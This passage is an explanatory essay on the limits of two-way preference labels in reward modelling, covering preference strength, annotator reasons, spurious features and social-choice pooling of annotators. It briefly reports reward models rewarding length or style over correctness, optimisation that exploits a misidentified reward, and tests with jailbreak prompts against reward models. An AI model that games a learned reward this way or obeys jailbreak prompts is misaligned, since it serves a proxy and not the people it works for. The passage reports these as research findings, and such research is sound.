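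The first developer values the careful model at 100 and the lively one at 1, while the second values them at 0.5 and 1. Both developers collect the same two records, one in which the warning won and one in which the lively opening won. An algorithm that receives identical data must return the same model to both, so one developer will get the wrong model. Choosing at random does not help, because at least one developer would get the wrong model at least half the time. More labels don't help either, because the two developers agree on the better response to every prompt.

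Whitfill and Slocum give an example with two models and three prompts. One model wins two prompts with improvements worth 0.2 each, and the other wins the third by correcting a medical error, an improvement worth 100. A method that only counts wins selects the first model.

The argument fails if training can reach a third model that gives both the warning and the lively opening line. Both developers would want that model, and two-way labels would be enough to identify it. The theorem also assumes that labels are noiseless, meaning they always mark the better response. A defender of two-way labels can argue that real annotators waver, and that how often they waver reveals how strong their preferences are.

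### Why frequency is a poor measure of importance

Whitfill and Slocum answer this reply with two examples. In the first, the two responses are identical except for an obvious spelling error in one. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Agreement depends largely on how easy a difference is to see, and nearly everyone will choose the better response in both cases. The Bradley-Terry model therefore gives both pairs about the same reward gap, although the medical correction matters far more.

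Training on how often each response wins can reward a trivial correction more than an important one. Suppose 60% of annotators notice a wrong dose and would pay $100 to have it corrected, while the other 40% miss it and choose at random. The correct response wins 80% of the time, which gives a reward gap of 1.39. A spelling fix worth ten cents that wins 99% of the time gets a gap more than three times as large. If the annotators had stated what each correction was worth to them, the average would have been $60 for the dose and ten cents for the spelling.

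Whitfill and Slocum also offer statistical evidence. They asked annotators to put a price on the improvement in each pair, and found that the prices were more concentrated around the centre, with thinner tails, than the logistic distribution they say Bradley-Terry implies. This evidence is weak because Bradley-Terry assumes a logistic distribution for the noise in judgments of a given pair, but makes no assumption about how the true gaps vary from one pair to the next.

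The examples have a more general form. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, consider a version of Bradley-Terry in which the amount of noise depends on the prompt:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{q(x)}\right)$$

The positive number $q(x)$ is the noise scale for prompt $x$, and a larger value brings the choice closer to a coin toss. Multiplying both the rewards and the noise scale for a prompt by the same positive number leaves every probability unchanged, so only the ratio of the reward gap to the noise scale can be inferred from choices. For example, a gap of 46 with a noise scale of 10 and a gap of 0.46 with a noise scale of 0.1 both produce 99% agreement.

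Because all comparisons on one prompt share the same noise scale, a developer can tell that one improvement to the drug answer is twice as large as another. But each prompt has its own unknown multiplier, so the developer can't compare improvements to the drug answer with improvements to the invitation. The standard model avoids this problem by assuming that all prompts are equally noisy. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) explain in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* that the difference between an annotator's biases towards two responses must follow the same logistic distribution for every prompt, response and annotator. If that were true, the developer could infer relative strength across prompts from frequencies. But the developer can't confirm it from two-way labels alone, because a different noise scale for each prompt would fit the same labels equally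 well.

### An election among strategies

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, prove that even unlimited, error-free comparisons may not lead to a model that is nearly as good as the best one. They treat a pretrained model as a collection of "circuits", or strategies for answering, and training as learning which circuit to use for which query. The model cannot tell all queries apart, so it must send many of them to the same circuit. For any query, the training algorithm can obtain a comparison of two circuits that always correctly identifies which gives the better response.

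Zhao and colleagues compare this process to an election in which the circuits are the candidates and the queries are the voters. Each query's ballot ranks the circuits by how well they answer it. Because the voters are queries, not annotators, the problem arises even if all annotators agree. Standard RLHF corresponds to a voting rule called the Borda count. Under this rule, a candidate earns points for its place in each voter's ranking. With three candidates, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none.

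The values below have the same structure as their introductory example. The model cannot distinguish the three queries, so it must use one circuit for all of them.

| Circuit | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total value | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3 |

Circuit C has the highest total value but never comes first. Circuit A beats it narrowly on two queries and loses to it by a wide margin on the third. The rankings do not record these margins, so the Borda count elects A.

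Switching to a different voting rule does not solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for any pretrained model and any training algorithm, some set of values makes the result worse than the best achievable model by a factor at least proportional to $\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of circuits. Voting theorists call this factor the distortion. Having 100 times as many circuits raises the lower bound tenfold. The result holds when queries greatly outnumber both the circuits and the model's internal representations of queries.

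The proof relies on the fact that rankings do not record how much the choice of circuit matters for each query. It divides the queries into groups that the model cannot reliably separate, and ranks a different circuit first for each group. Any algorithm that learns from these rankings must rarely use at least one group's top-ranked circuit. The proof then makes that circuit worth almost 1 for that group, and every other circuit worth almost nothing. For the remaining queries, all circuits are worth nearly the same. These values produce exactly the rankings that the algorithm was given, so it could not have used them to determine which group to prioritise.

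This is a worst-case result, so a developer can't use it to predict how large the loss will be on ordinary data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work found preference data sufficient when noise follows the standard Bradley-Terry model. They doubt that noise depends so reliably on preference strength in practice, and point out that a developer would have to know the exact relationship in advance. They also prove an even higher bound, proportional to $m$, for a different form of Bradley-Terry in which a response worth $u_1$ beats one worth $u_2$ with probability $u_1/(u_1+u_2)$. Under that rule, values of 0.9 and 0.1 produce the same 90% agreement as values of 0.09 and 0.01, so a developer again can't tell from agreement rates how much is at stake on each query.

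Zhao and colleagues use backtracking, in which a model goes back over its reasoning to correct possible mistakes, as a realistic example. They selected 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, each with two correct answers, only one of which backtracked. Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as the annotator, preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. This is a reasonable choice when both answers are correct, but training on it teaches the model to avoid a habit that could help with harder questions. Backtracking would then be the compromise candidate, like circuit C. The experiment does not show that people would choose the same way.

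Zhao and colleagues propose collecting a small number of numerical ratings. They cite a voting result in which distortion stays below a constant with a number of ratings that grows only with the square of the logarithm of $m$. A developer might therefore need to record preference strength for only a fraction of the data. The ratings could be flags on especially bad responses or statements of how strong a particular preference is. For tasks where success is close to all-or-nothing, Zhao and colleagues also suggest telling annotators to record a tie unless one response is significantly better, which removes the small wins that outvote large ones.

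### Levels, sliders and money

Asking how strong a preference is makes trade-offs possible only if the answers are on a scale that lets a developer add them up across prompts.

Ordered levels such as "slightly better", "better" and "much better" show which preferences are stronger, but not by how much. Suppose a change to the model makes one answer much better and four answers slightly worse. If a developer codes the levels as 1, 2 and 3, the losses outweigh the gain by 4 to 3. If the codes are 1, 3 and 10, the gain outweighs the losses by 10 to 4. Both codings preserve the annotators' order, so the labels give no reason to choose one over the other.

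*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) classes several common ways of using preference levels as heuristics, including margins and losses scaled by strength. It instead proposes ordinal regression, a statistical method that treats each level as an interval on an underlying scale. Annotators report the level whose interval contains the difference they perceive, and the boundaries between levels need not be evenly spaced. The method works across prompts only if those boundaries stay in the same place. Khorasani and colleagues point out that if the boundaries vary freely by prompt, any change in the noise scale can be explained as a change in the boundaries. If annotators judge "much better" relative to the type of prompt, a birthday invitation and an answer about a drug can get the same label even though the stakes are very different.

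Khorasani and colleagues also work out when strength labels could be used to determine the noise scale. Suppose a developer knows in advance how many points of reward each level stands for and uses these as margins. The margins can determine the scale only if no assignment of scores to the responses makes every margin equal the difference between the two responses' scores. A prompt with only one pair of responses never meets this condition, because giving the winner a score equal to the margin and the loser a score of zero reproduces the margin. Almost every prompt in the two public datasets they examined has only one pair. Excluding records that compare a response with itself, the condition held for none of the 6,765 training prompts in HelpSteer2 and for 12 of the 22,756 in HelpSteer3. Even when the condition holds, the labels are not enough, because the theorem assumes the model's underlying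 comparison scores are already known.

A slider produces a number, such as 0 for "equally good" or 100 for "far better". A developer can treat 80 as twice 40 only if the annotator moves the slider in proportion to how much better one response is. The slider also has a maximum, so an annotator who has marked one drug warning at 100 cannot record that the next is ten times as important. Annotators may also use the scale differently for each prompt, as they may with levels.

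Whitfill and Slocum propose measuring preference strength in money because people already use it to compare unlike things. Their annotators state the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. An improvement valued at $5 should therefore be worth as much as five improvements valued at $1, whatever the prompts. Whitfill and Slocum argue that a five-point rating scale lacks this property, because a rating of 5 does not mean five times as good as a rating of 1.

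The step from price to value relies on an assumption that economists call quasi-linear utility: every dollar is worth the same to a person, however many they have already spent. If $M$ is the annotator's money and $w$ the highest acceptable price, the annotator is indifferent between the two options at exactly that price:

$$r(x,y_{\text{better}})+M-w=r(x,y_{\text{worse}})+M$$

Hence $w=r(x,y_{\text{better}})-r(x,y_{\text{worse}})$, which is the reward gap itself. Whitfill and Slocum train the reward model to match these sums by minimizing the squared error. They prove that, with accurate sums for every prompt and every pair of responses, maximizing average reward always selects the developer's favourite feasible model. (Their annotators stated sums without paying them, so the result's relevance depends on how reliable such statements are.)

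The assumption is reasonable for small sums but less so for large ones. A person with $1,000 can't offer $10,000 for a warning that might save their life, so the price they state understates the warning's value relative to that of a good opening line. A dollar is also worth more to a poor annotator than to a rich one. Whitfill and Slocum adjust for this by dividing each annotator's sums by the standard deviation of those sums, which measures how widely they vary.

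That adjustment can erase the differences that money is supposed to capture. Suppose one annotator sees only drug questions, with a standard deviation of $50, and another sees only invitations, with a standard deviation of $0.50. A drug warning valued at $100 and an opening line valued at $1 then both become 2. Giving every annotator a similar mix of prompts avoids this. Another option, which Whitfill and Slocum also used for part of their dataset, is to have annotators value each improvement relative to a reference improvement set at 1, instead of in dollars.

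### Two-way choices that escape the theorem

The theorem covers only comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues argue that neither Bradley-Terry nor their alternative, which uses ordinary classification, requires this restriction. A reward model scores a prompt and a response together, so an annotator could compare an answer to one prompt with an answer to another.

The experiments used two datasets from Anthropic and six base models, with an existing reward model in place of human annotators. With 40,000 comparisons, reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs outperformed those trained on same-prompt pairs. The advantage was greatest when the two responses to a prompt were similar in quality, because comparing them provided little information for training.

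However, this does not solve the problem of trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum prove that preferences over models determine the values $r(x,y)$ only up to a common multiplier and a separate constant for each prompt. Adding 50 to the value of every possible invitation raises the total for every model by 50 and changes no choice between models. But it can reverse whether a given invitation is "better" than a given drug warning, so the developer's preferences do not settle which is better. The simulated annotator could compare the two because it gave every response an absolute score, whereas a person might judge each response by the standards of its own task.

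The test also involved no trade-offs between prompts. Sun and colleagues had each reward model pick the best of 500 responses to each prompt, so it could choose the best response to the drug prompt without having to choose a worse one for the invitation.

The theorem does not apply to a different kind of cross-prompt question. A developer can ask whether replacing the bad drug advice with the warning is a more important improvement than replacing the dull opening line with the lively one. The first developer in the example would choose the warning and the second the opening line, so their data would no longer be identical. The answer is still a two-way label, and it amounts to a choice between the careful model and the lively one.

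Choices of this kind can also reveal how much stronger one preference is than another. Suppose one model always uses the lively opening but never gives the warning, while another always uses the dull opening and gives the warning in a share $p$ of cases. The first developer is indifferent when $100p=1$, or $p=1\%$. A series of two-way choices with different values of $p$ would locate that point and show that the developer values the warning 100 times as much as the opening line. Whitfill and Slocum mention choices between lotteries as a possible future method, but they claim in their abstract that no algorithm relying solely on ordinal comparisons can systematically recover the preferred model, which is broader than their theorem. The data lack any comparison that spans prompts, and recording a number for the strength of each preference is one way to supply it.

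Such comparisons may not be practical. Whitfill and Slocum estimate that an annotator might need weeks to decide between two complete models such as GPT-4o and Grok 3. When they had people choose between models, they used pairs that differed on only three prompts. A price might provide the same information in one step, if people can state it accurately.

A developer who already knows which distinctions matter can also build those priorities into the data. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) studies labels that record the best of $N$ sampled responses. The learned gap between two responses grows with $N$, and grows faster when more of the sampled responses fall between them in quality. A developer could therefore widen the gap between harmful and acceptable answers by choosing what to sample. This would work for drug warnings in general, but not for an unexpected danger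 that only the annotator notices.

### How often trade-offs bind

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. Their argument relies on the possibility that a model could give the best response to every prompt, and so would have no trade-offs to make. When improving one answer limits how far training can improve another, it also matters how much better the preferred response is.

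Whitfill and Slocum looked for such conflicts in a DPO training run by tracking the loss on 100 validation examples. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Since every pair starts DPO with the same loss, a higher final loss means training lowered the odds of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that ordinary training makes trade-offs between prompts without any information about which trade-offs to make.

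The figure comes from a single run, and sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 19% to 36%. It also does not show that the conflicts were unavoidable. Validation examples are not part of the training data, so the model may have done worse on some of them because it generalized poorly, or because their labels contradicted those of similar examples. Demonstrating a real trade-off would require showing that no reachable model could do better on these examples without doing worse on others. The percentage also does not show whether the 27 losses involved drug warnings or opening lines.

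In the test with three-prompt models, however, training on two-way labels and training on stated prices favoured the same model in 353 of 401 cases, so strength changed the choice in about 12%. This suggests that counting wins often leads to the right choice, though the figure is not an estimate for ordinary training either, where a model must balance thousands of prompts.

Larger networks may have fewer conflicts because they can distinguish more prompts, but they still face the conflict that comes from the penalty for departing from the reference model. Whitfill and Slocum note that this penalty is equivalent to a limit on the policy's total movement, so movement on one prompt leaves less for the others. With $\beta=1$, learned gaps of 2.2 for both the warning and the opening line would multiply the odds of each by 9. Gaps of 4 and 0.4 would instead multiply the odds by 55 for the warning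 and 1.5 for the opening line. Even if a network could treat every prompt separately, training would need the sizes of the gaps to divide the movement between prompts.

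## The case for recording reasons

Preference strength measures how much better an annotator finds one response, but not why. If an annotator would pay $100 to replace the dangerous drug advice with the warning, that sum covers every difference between the two texts. Few people would pay that much for a politer tone, so a developer can infer that tone was probably not the reason. But the developer can't tell from the sum whether the reason was, for example, the mention of bleeding or the referral to a pharmacist. Supporters of recording reasons want annotators to state which difference decided their choice.

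### Eight differences and one label

Suppose the preferred answer to a question about a drug differs from the rejected one in eight ways: it names the risk of bleeding, refers the user to a pharmacist, is longer, is more polite, uses a bulleted list, restates the question, cites a source and avoids jargon. Suppose also that exactly one of these features decided the choice, and that the developer considers all eight equally likely. The developer's uncertainty about which one it was is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. The label removes none of this uncertainty, because the annotator would have chosen the same response whichever feature mattered. If the annotator also names the decisive feature, that removes all 3 bits.

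More comparisons could also identify the decisive feature, but a two-way label carries at most 1 bit, so the developer would need at least three to pick it out of eight. The first would compare an answer that has four of the features with an answer that has the other four, and the annotator's choice would show which group contains the decisive one. The second would split that group in half, and the third would separate the last two features. If the annotator picks the wrong response 10% of the time, each label carries only 0.53 bits and the minimum rises to six. People can also name the wrong feature. An annotator who names the right one 70% of the time, and otherwise any of the other seven with equal probability, supplies about 1.28 bits, still more than a single comparison can.

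Developers rarely design comparisons this carefully. They usually sample responses from a language model, and if features always occur together in the samples, developers can't use the labels to tell which of them affected the preferences. If every answer that names the bleeding risk also mentions a pharmacist, a million labels will still leave 1 bit of uncertainty.

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) describe a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough for toys. In every comparison the large box is red and the small one is blue, so a reward model can fit the labels perfectly from colour alone. In their simulation of a similar case, a reward model trained only on images and comparisons correctly predicted 83% of new preferences while the larger cube stayed red, but only 17% after they swapped the colours.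 In a version without images, increasing the data from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task helped the comparison-only model very little.

This kind of error can get worse once training optimizes the reward. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) found that optimizing a misidentified reward tends to push the policy into situations unlike the training data, where the learned reward is high and the true reward is low. It also found that noisy labels can make the problem worse.

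### Length and style in place of correctness

In text, the counterpart of the red box is often length or formatting. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer responses are over-represented among chosen responses in preference datasets. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models and language-model judges preferred structured responses 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1% of the time. According to *SteerRM* (2026), many reward models did little better than chance on the hard setting of RM-Bench, a test that controls for style.

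Benchmarks can have the same flaw. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automated search for shortcuts in RewardBench 2, a set of human preferences used to test reward models. In the maths questions, a didactic opening line counted for more than correctness.

A developer cannot simply remove the influence of length, because length sometimes matters. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites tests of two methods that weaken the link between length and reward. Both methods lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* that a long response may win one comparison because it is comprehensive, and a short response may win another because it is concise. A stated reason for each preference would let the developer distinguish these cases.

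### What a reason adds in bits

Let $V$ be what the annotator values, $S$ the prompt and the two responses, $L$ the label and $R$ the reason. The chain rule for mutual information gives

$$I(V;L,R\mid S)=I(V;L\mid S)+I(V;R\mid L,S)$$

The last term is the information that the reason adds about the annotator's values beyond what the texts and the label provide. It is never negative. It is 3 bits in the example with eight features, but it would be zero if an annotator wrote "more helpful" every time. The data-processing inequality still applies, now to the label and the reason together. Reasons can therefore raise the limit on what a model could learn about people, but they do not guarantee that training will get closer to that limit.

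Just and colleagues ask a different question, which is whether reasons help a model learn to predict labels from fewer examples. They compare a model trained with reasons, whose parameters are $\theta_r$, to one trained without them, whose parameters are $\theta_0$. Their theorem assumes two conditions:

- **The reason and the label nearly determine each other.** $H(L\mid R)\le\eta_2$ and $H(R\mid L)\le\eta_1$, where both limits are small.
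- **The model trained with reasons takes little else from the texts.** $I(\theta_r;S\mid L,R)\le\delta$, where $\delta$ is small.

The generalization error is the difference between a model's average loss on its training data and on new data. With $n$ examples and a constant $c$ for how widely the loss varies, it is at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2c^2}{n}\big(I(\theta_r;L)+\delta+\eta_1\big)}\ \text{ with reasons,}\qquad \sqrt{\tfrac{2c^2}{n}\big(I(\theta_0;L)+I(\theta_0;S\mid L)\big)}\ \text{ without.}$$

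The first term should be similar for both models if both predict well. The advantage of reasons then depends on $I(\theta_0;S\mid L)$, which measures how much information the ordinary model takes from the texts beyond the label, including irrelevant details such as length. Suppose the first term is 10 for both models, $I(\theta_0;S\mid L)$ is 30, and $\delta+\eta_1$ is 6. The total is 16 with reasons and 40 without, so training with reasons needs 40% as many examples for the same guarantee.

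This compares upper limits on error, so the actual error could still be larger with reasons than without them. Just and colleagues also say they only partly justify the second condition, because a full justification would depend on the training algorithm.

The first condition causes a more basic difficulty. A reason cannot add more about the annotator's values than it contains beyond the label, so

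$$I(V;R\mid L,S)\le H(R\mid L)\le\eta_1$$

In the example with eight features, $\eta_1$ would have to be at least 3 bits for a single pair. The proof applies these quantities to the whole training set, where such bits can add up over many pairs. The guarantee is therefore tightest when reasons add little information beyond the verdict. The theorem supports using reasons to learn labels efficiently, but it doesn't show that reasons reveal more about what people value.

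A second theorem in the same work concerns $I(L;R\mid S)$, the information that a reason provides about the label. In it, Just and colleagues reduce the reason to the response it supports. If the reason supports the preferred response only half the time, it provides no information. If it always does, it removes all the uncertainty that the texts leave about the label, which is 0.97 bits for a pair on which annotators would split 60 to 40 and 0.29 bits for a 95-to-5 split. Reasons are most informative in this sense when the choice is hard to predict. But the developer already has the label, and the theorem treats "it is shorter" and "it warns about bleeding" as the same reason whenever they support the same response.

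In the experiments, language models wrote the reasons after seeing the two responses and the winner. The models had no access to the annotator, so $I(V;R\mid L,S)$ was zero. Training on such reasons can help only by making the existing information easier to learn.

### Preferences as products of reasons

The philosophical argument for recording reasons is about how preferences extend to cases that the data do not cover. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls preference a "thin" concept because it conveys only that one option is better. It contrasts preference with "thick" concepts such as health, humour and beauty, which describe something as well as evaluate it. In the paper's account, people construct preferences from reasons and values by evaluating the options under several thick concepts, weighing the evaluations against each other where they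 can, and then deciding. A two-way label records only the decision. The paper argues that developers who do not know the reasons are unlikely to model how a person's preferences extend to new options in ways the person would endorse.

For example, one annotator might prefer the drug warning because it protects the user from serious harm. This reason also applies to a question about mixing cleaning products, even though the answer would mention neither drugs nor pharmacists. Another annotator might prefer the same response because they think chatbots should leave health questions to professionals. That reason doesn't apply to the cleaning products question, but it counts against answering a harmless question about vitamins. The two annotators give the same label but would want different behaviour in both new cases.

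Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) make the same point about public policy in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*. A household may install solar panels for sustainability, to save money, or both, and a government planning subsidies needs to know which. The paper uses a survey in which 1,376 people in a Dutch municipality divided 100 points among six energy policies and could explain their choices. About 64% gave at least one explanation.

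Liscio and colleagues draw on the philosophical view that valuing something means treating it as a reason when deliberating. When a participant's choice and explanation suggest different values, their methods favor the explanation. Taking account of these conflicts brought the estimates of people's value priorities closer to those of human evaluators, though the evaluators may also have misread the participants.

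Knowing someone's values does not settle what to do when those values conflict. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) addresses this by having participants describe their values on "values cards" and then linking the cards in a "moral graph". A link records broad agreement that one value is wiser than another in a particular context. Preference strength could serve a similar purpose in ordinary annotation by indicating how much the stated reason mattered.

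Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would want more than an extra field on the annotation form. They argue that judging a concept like helpfulness requires working out what the user wants and whether the response serves that goal, so helpfulness is not just a feature of the text. They also reject preferences as the final target of alignment and argue that AI systems should instead follow standards that suit their social role and that the people affected have agreed on.

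### The forms a reason can take

Annotators can give reasons in several forms, which differ in what they can express.

| Form | Example for the drug question | What it is best at expressing |
|---|---|---|
| Tag from a list | "Safety" | A ground in the same words for every annotator, so that a developer can count it |
| Marked span of text | A highlight on the recommended dose | The exact place where a response succeeds or fails |
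| Free sentence | "Ibuprofen is risky because this user takes warfarin" | A ground that nobody anticipated, or the condition under which it applies |
| Full critique | A paragraph that approves the warning but criticizes its length | Several grounds, including faults in the preferred response |
| Corrected response | The bad advice, rewritten to include a warning | What a good answer would contain, even if neither response was good |

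Tags are the easiest form to put into a formula. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, had people compare two simulated drives and name the feature most responsible for their preference. The list had seven features, including speed and distance to other cars, so an answer could carry up to 2.81 bits. They assumed that a person names feature $f$ with probability

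$$P(f)=\frac{\exp(b\,w_f\,|\Delta_f|)}{\sum_i \exp(b\,w_i\,|\Delta_i|)}$$

where $w_f$ is the importance of the feature to the person, $\Delta_f$ is how much the two drives differ in it, and $b$ is how reliably the person answers. If someone names speed although the two drives had nearly the same speed, then speed probably matters a great deal to them. Basu and colleagues also tried an "I don't know" option, which they expected people to use when all the features contributed about equally.

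When several features matter, a single tag can't record them all. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) let annotators select any number of tags for a robot's path, such as "safe clearance" and "shorter path". With eight tags there are 255 ways to select at least one, so an answer could carry almost 8 bits. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) goes further and asks annotators to compare the options on each feature separately, which can also show where the losing option was better.

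However, a list of tags cannot include every reason for a preference. Nobody would think to add a tag for an invitation whose opening line insults one of the guests, but an annotator could explain the problem in a sentence. A full critique could explain it too, but the decisive point may be harder to find among everything else the annotator noticed.

A correction can resolve the problem of many differences without any explanation. If the annotator changes only the sentence about the dose, the two responses differ in nothing else, so a two-way label on the pair identifies what mattered. The correction does not reveal the general rule behind the change, which a sentence of explanation could state.

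### When a reason adds little or misleads

Defenders of plain labels can reply that most reasons are obvious. Anyone who compares the drug warning with the dangerous advice can guess why someone preferred the warning. If a reader gives the bleeding risk a probability of 95% and divides the rest equally among the other seven features, only 0.43 bits of uncertainty remain, instead of 3 bits. A language model can also make such guesses. *RewardExplainer* (2026) prompts a model to read two responses and list the differences that may explain a reward model's preference, though a person's reasons may be different.

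The reply is convincing for pairs like this one, but much less so for the insulting invitation, where the reason would surprise most readers. A developer could save annotators' time by requesting reasons only when a language model predicts them with low confidence, but this would miss cases where the model's prediction is confident and wrong.

Developers can also separate features without asking for reasons. One method is to train on ties. If annotators judge a long and a short answer equally good, the pair is evidence that length alone should earn no reward. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) selects ties for training by estimating how each would change a model's reliance on such features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* describes another method, adding pairs in which the response with the unwanted feature loses. These methods can break a correlation that more labels of the original kind would leave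 intact. But someone must first suspect the feature, whereas an annotator who gives reasons can point out one that the developer never considered.

A more serious objection is that the stated reason may not have caused the choice. An annotator might choose a response because it looks thorough, then write that it is more accurate. If the two responses are equally accurate, training on that reason teaches the model to rate one as more accurate than the other.

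Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that some psychologists regard reasons mainly as justifications for actions that have other causes. They reply that such reasons are still useful if the aim is to build systems that act on grounds people can justify. That aim is coherent, but the recorded reason then reflects what the annotator would defend, which may differ from what led them to choose the label. If the label and the reason conflict, a developer who trains on both has to decide which should prevail.

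## The case that more is lost after the label than in it

Suppose every annotator records a preference, its exact strength and an honest reason. A standard pipeline would still merge everyone's records into one dataset, fit one score to each response and train one policy on the scores. On one view, these later stages lose more information than the label does, so most of the extra detail would never reach the model.

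### Pooling as an election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what they call hidden context: anything that influences annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. The annotator's identity is a common example. They prove that Bradley-Terry training on pooled choices ranks responses by their Borda count, provided that annotators compare all pairs equally often and the reward model can give each response any score. Expressed in win rates, the Borda count of a response $a$ is its average chance of winning against the others:

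$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|A|-1}\sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b)$$

Here $A$ is the set of responses to the prompt, and $p(a,b)$ is the share of annotators who prefer $a$ to $b$. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives a short proof. Training converges when the reward model predicts each response's average win rate in the data. A response with a higher average win rate therefore has a higher score.

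The voters in this example are people who disagree, whereas in Zhao and colleagues' election among circuits they were queries, and the problem would arise even if all annotators agreed. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose response X gives more advice on application essays and response Y explains the grant. Suppose also that 60% of users gain 1 from X and nothing from Y, while 40% gain 5 from Y and nothing from X.

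If everyone picks the response they gain from, X wins 60% of the comparisons, and training gives it a reward lead of $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. But the average gain per person is $0.6\times1=0.6$ for X and $0.4\times5=2$ for Y, so Y is better by 1.4. The reward gap would be the same if the grant information were worth 500 to the minority instead of 5.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always rank responses by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. They also show that, under a mild condition on the shape of the noise, the ranking is correct if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. The deviations in the college example don't follow the same distribution, because people differ far more about Y than about X.

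The ranking also depends on which other responses the developer samples. Suppose the developer adds a response Z, a clumsier version of Y that everyone ranks just below Y. X still beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. Y beats X 40% of the time and always beats Z, so its count is 0.7, and training now puts Y first. This helps the low-income students here, but nobody's preferences have changed. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that Borda can pass over an option that beats every other one head-to-head. The survey describes a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates.

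According to the survey, many prominent projects reduce the annotators' labels for each pair to a majority vote before fitting the reward model, and treat the other labels as noise. A 60-to-40 split and a 95-to-5 split then produce the same record.

### How much pooling can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, bound the loss. They assume each person values every response between 0 and 1, and prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(a)-u(b)))$, where $u$ is that person's utility. A larger $\kappa$ means people more reliably choose the response they value more. Like Zhao and colleagues, they measure the loss by distortion, here the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 2 means users may get only half the average utility that was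 possible.

The bounds are multiples or powers of one quantity:

$$D(\kappa)=\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below $D$, however many people take part. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains the policy towards the equilibrium of the comparison game that Christiano's post describes, achieves exactly $D$. If the policy can move any distance from the reference model, RLHF and DPO have a distortion above $D$ and at most $D^2$. When $\kappa=4.6$, which means a person picks a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, $D$ is 2.34 and $D^2$ is about 5.5.

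The lower bound comes from populations whose choices look like coin flips. With $\kappa=4.6$, suppose 10.5% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The other 89.5% value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.05. Each comparison then splits 50-50, because a few people who almost always choose the special response balance many who lean slightly against it. The special response has an average utility of 0.105, against 0.045 for each of the others, but no method can identify it from the labels.

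Careful annotators can make the problem worse, because the more reliably people choose, the less their choices reveal about how much they care. On Gölz and colleagues' scale, the majority's gain in the college example becomes 0.2 and the minority's becomes 1. At $\kappa=4.6$, the majority has so little at stake that it picks the response it likes less 29% of the time, while the minority almost never does. Y, the better response, then wins 57% of the comparisons, so training favours it. X wins only if $\kappa$ exceeds 8, where someone with the largest possible gain makes a mistake about once in 3,000 comparisons.

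These results only partly support attributing the loss to the later stages. Gölz and colleagues note that many comparisons from the same person would reveal that person's utilities, up to an added constant. The unavoidable factor of 2.34 therefore results from combining labels that carry little information with anonymous pooling. Only RLHF's additional loss over Nash learning is due to the training method alone. At $\kappa=4.6$, with no limit on how far the policy can move, that additional loss is at most another factor of 2.34.

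### Several standards in one score

A single score hides disagreement between standards as well as between people. One person may judge by several standards, or a developer may ask different annotators to apply different ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the second case on an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and honesty and the other half for harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together.

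They then took jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and paired a safe response with a harmful one for each. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful response higher, and how often it agreed with annotators about which response to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

| Training labels | Output of the reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees on helpfulness |
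|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | One score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | One score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | One score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Range of scores, judged by its low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The combined model preferred the harmful response nearly seven times as often as the model trained on harmlessness alone. This is good evidence of a loss after labeling, because the dataset recorded which standard applied to each pair, but the reward model did not receive that information.

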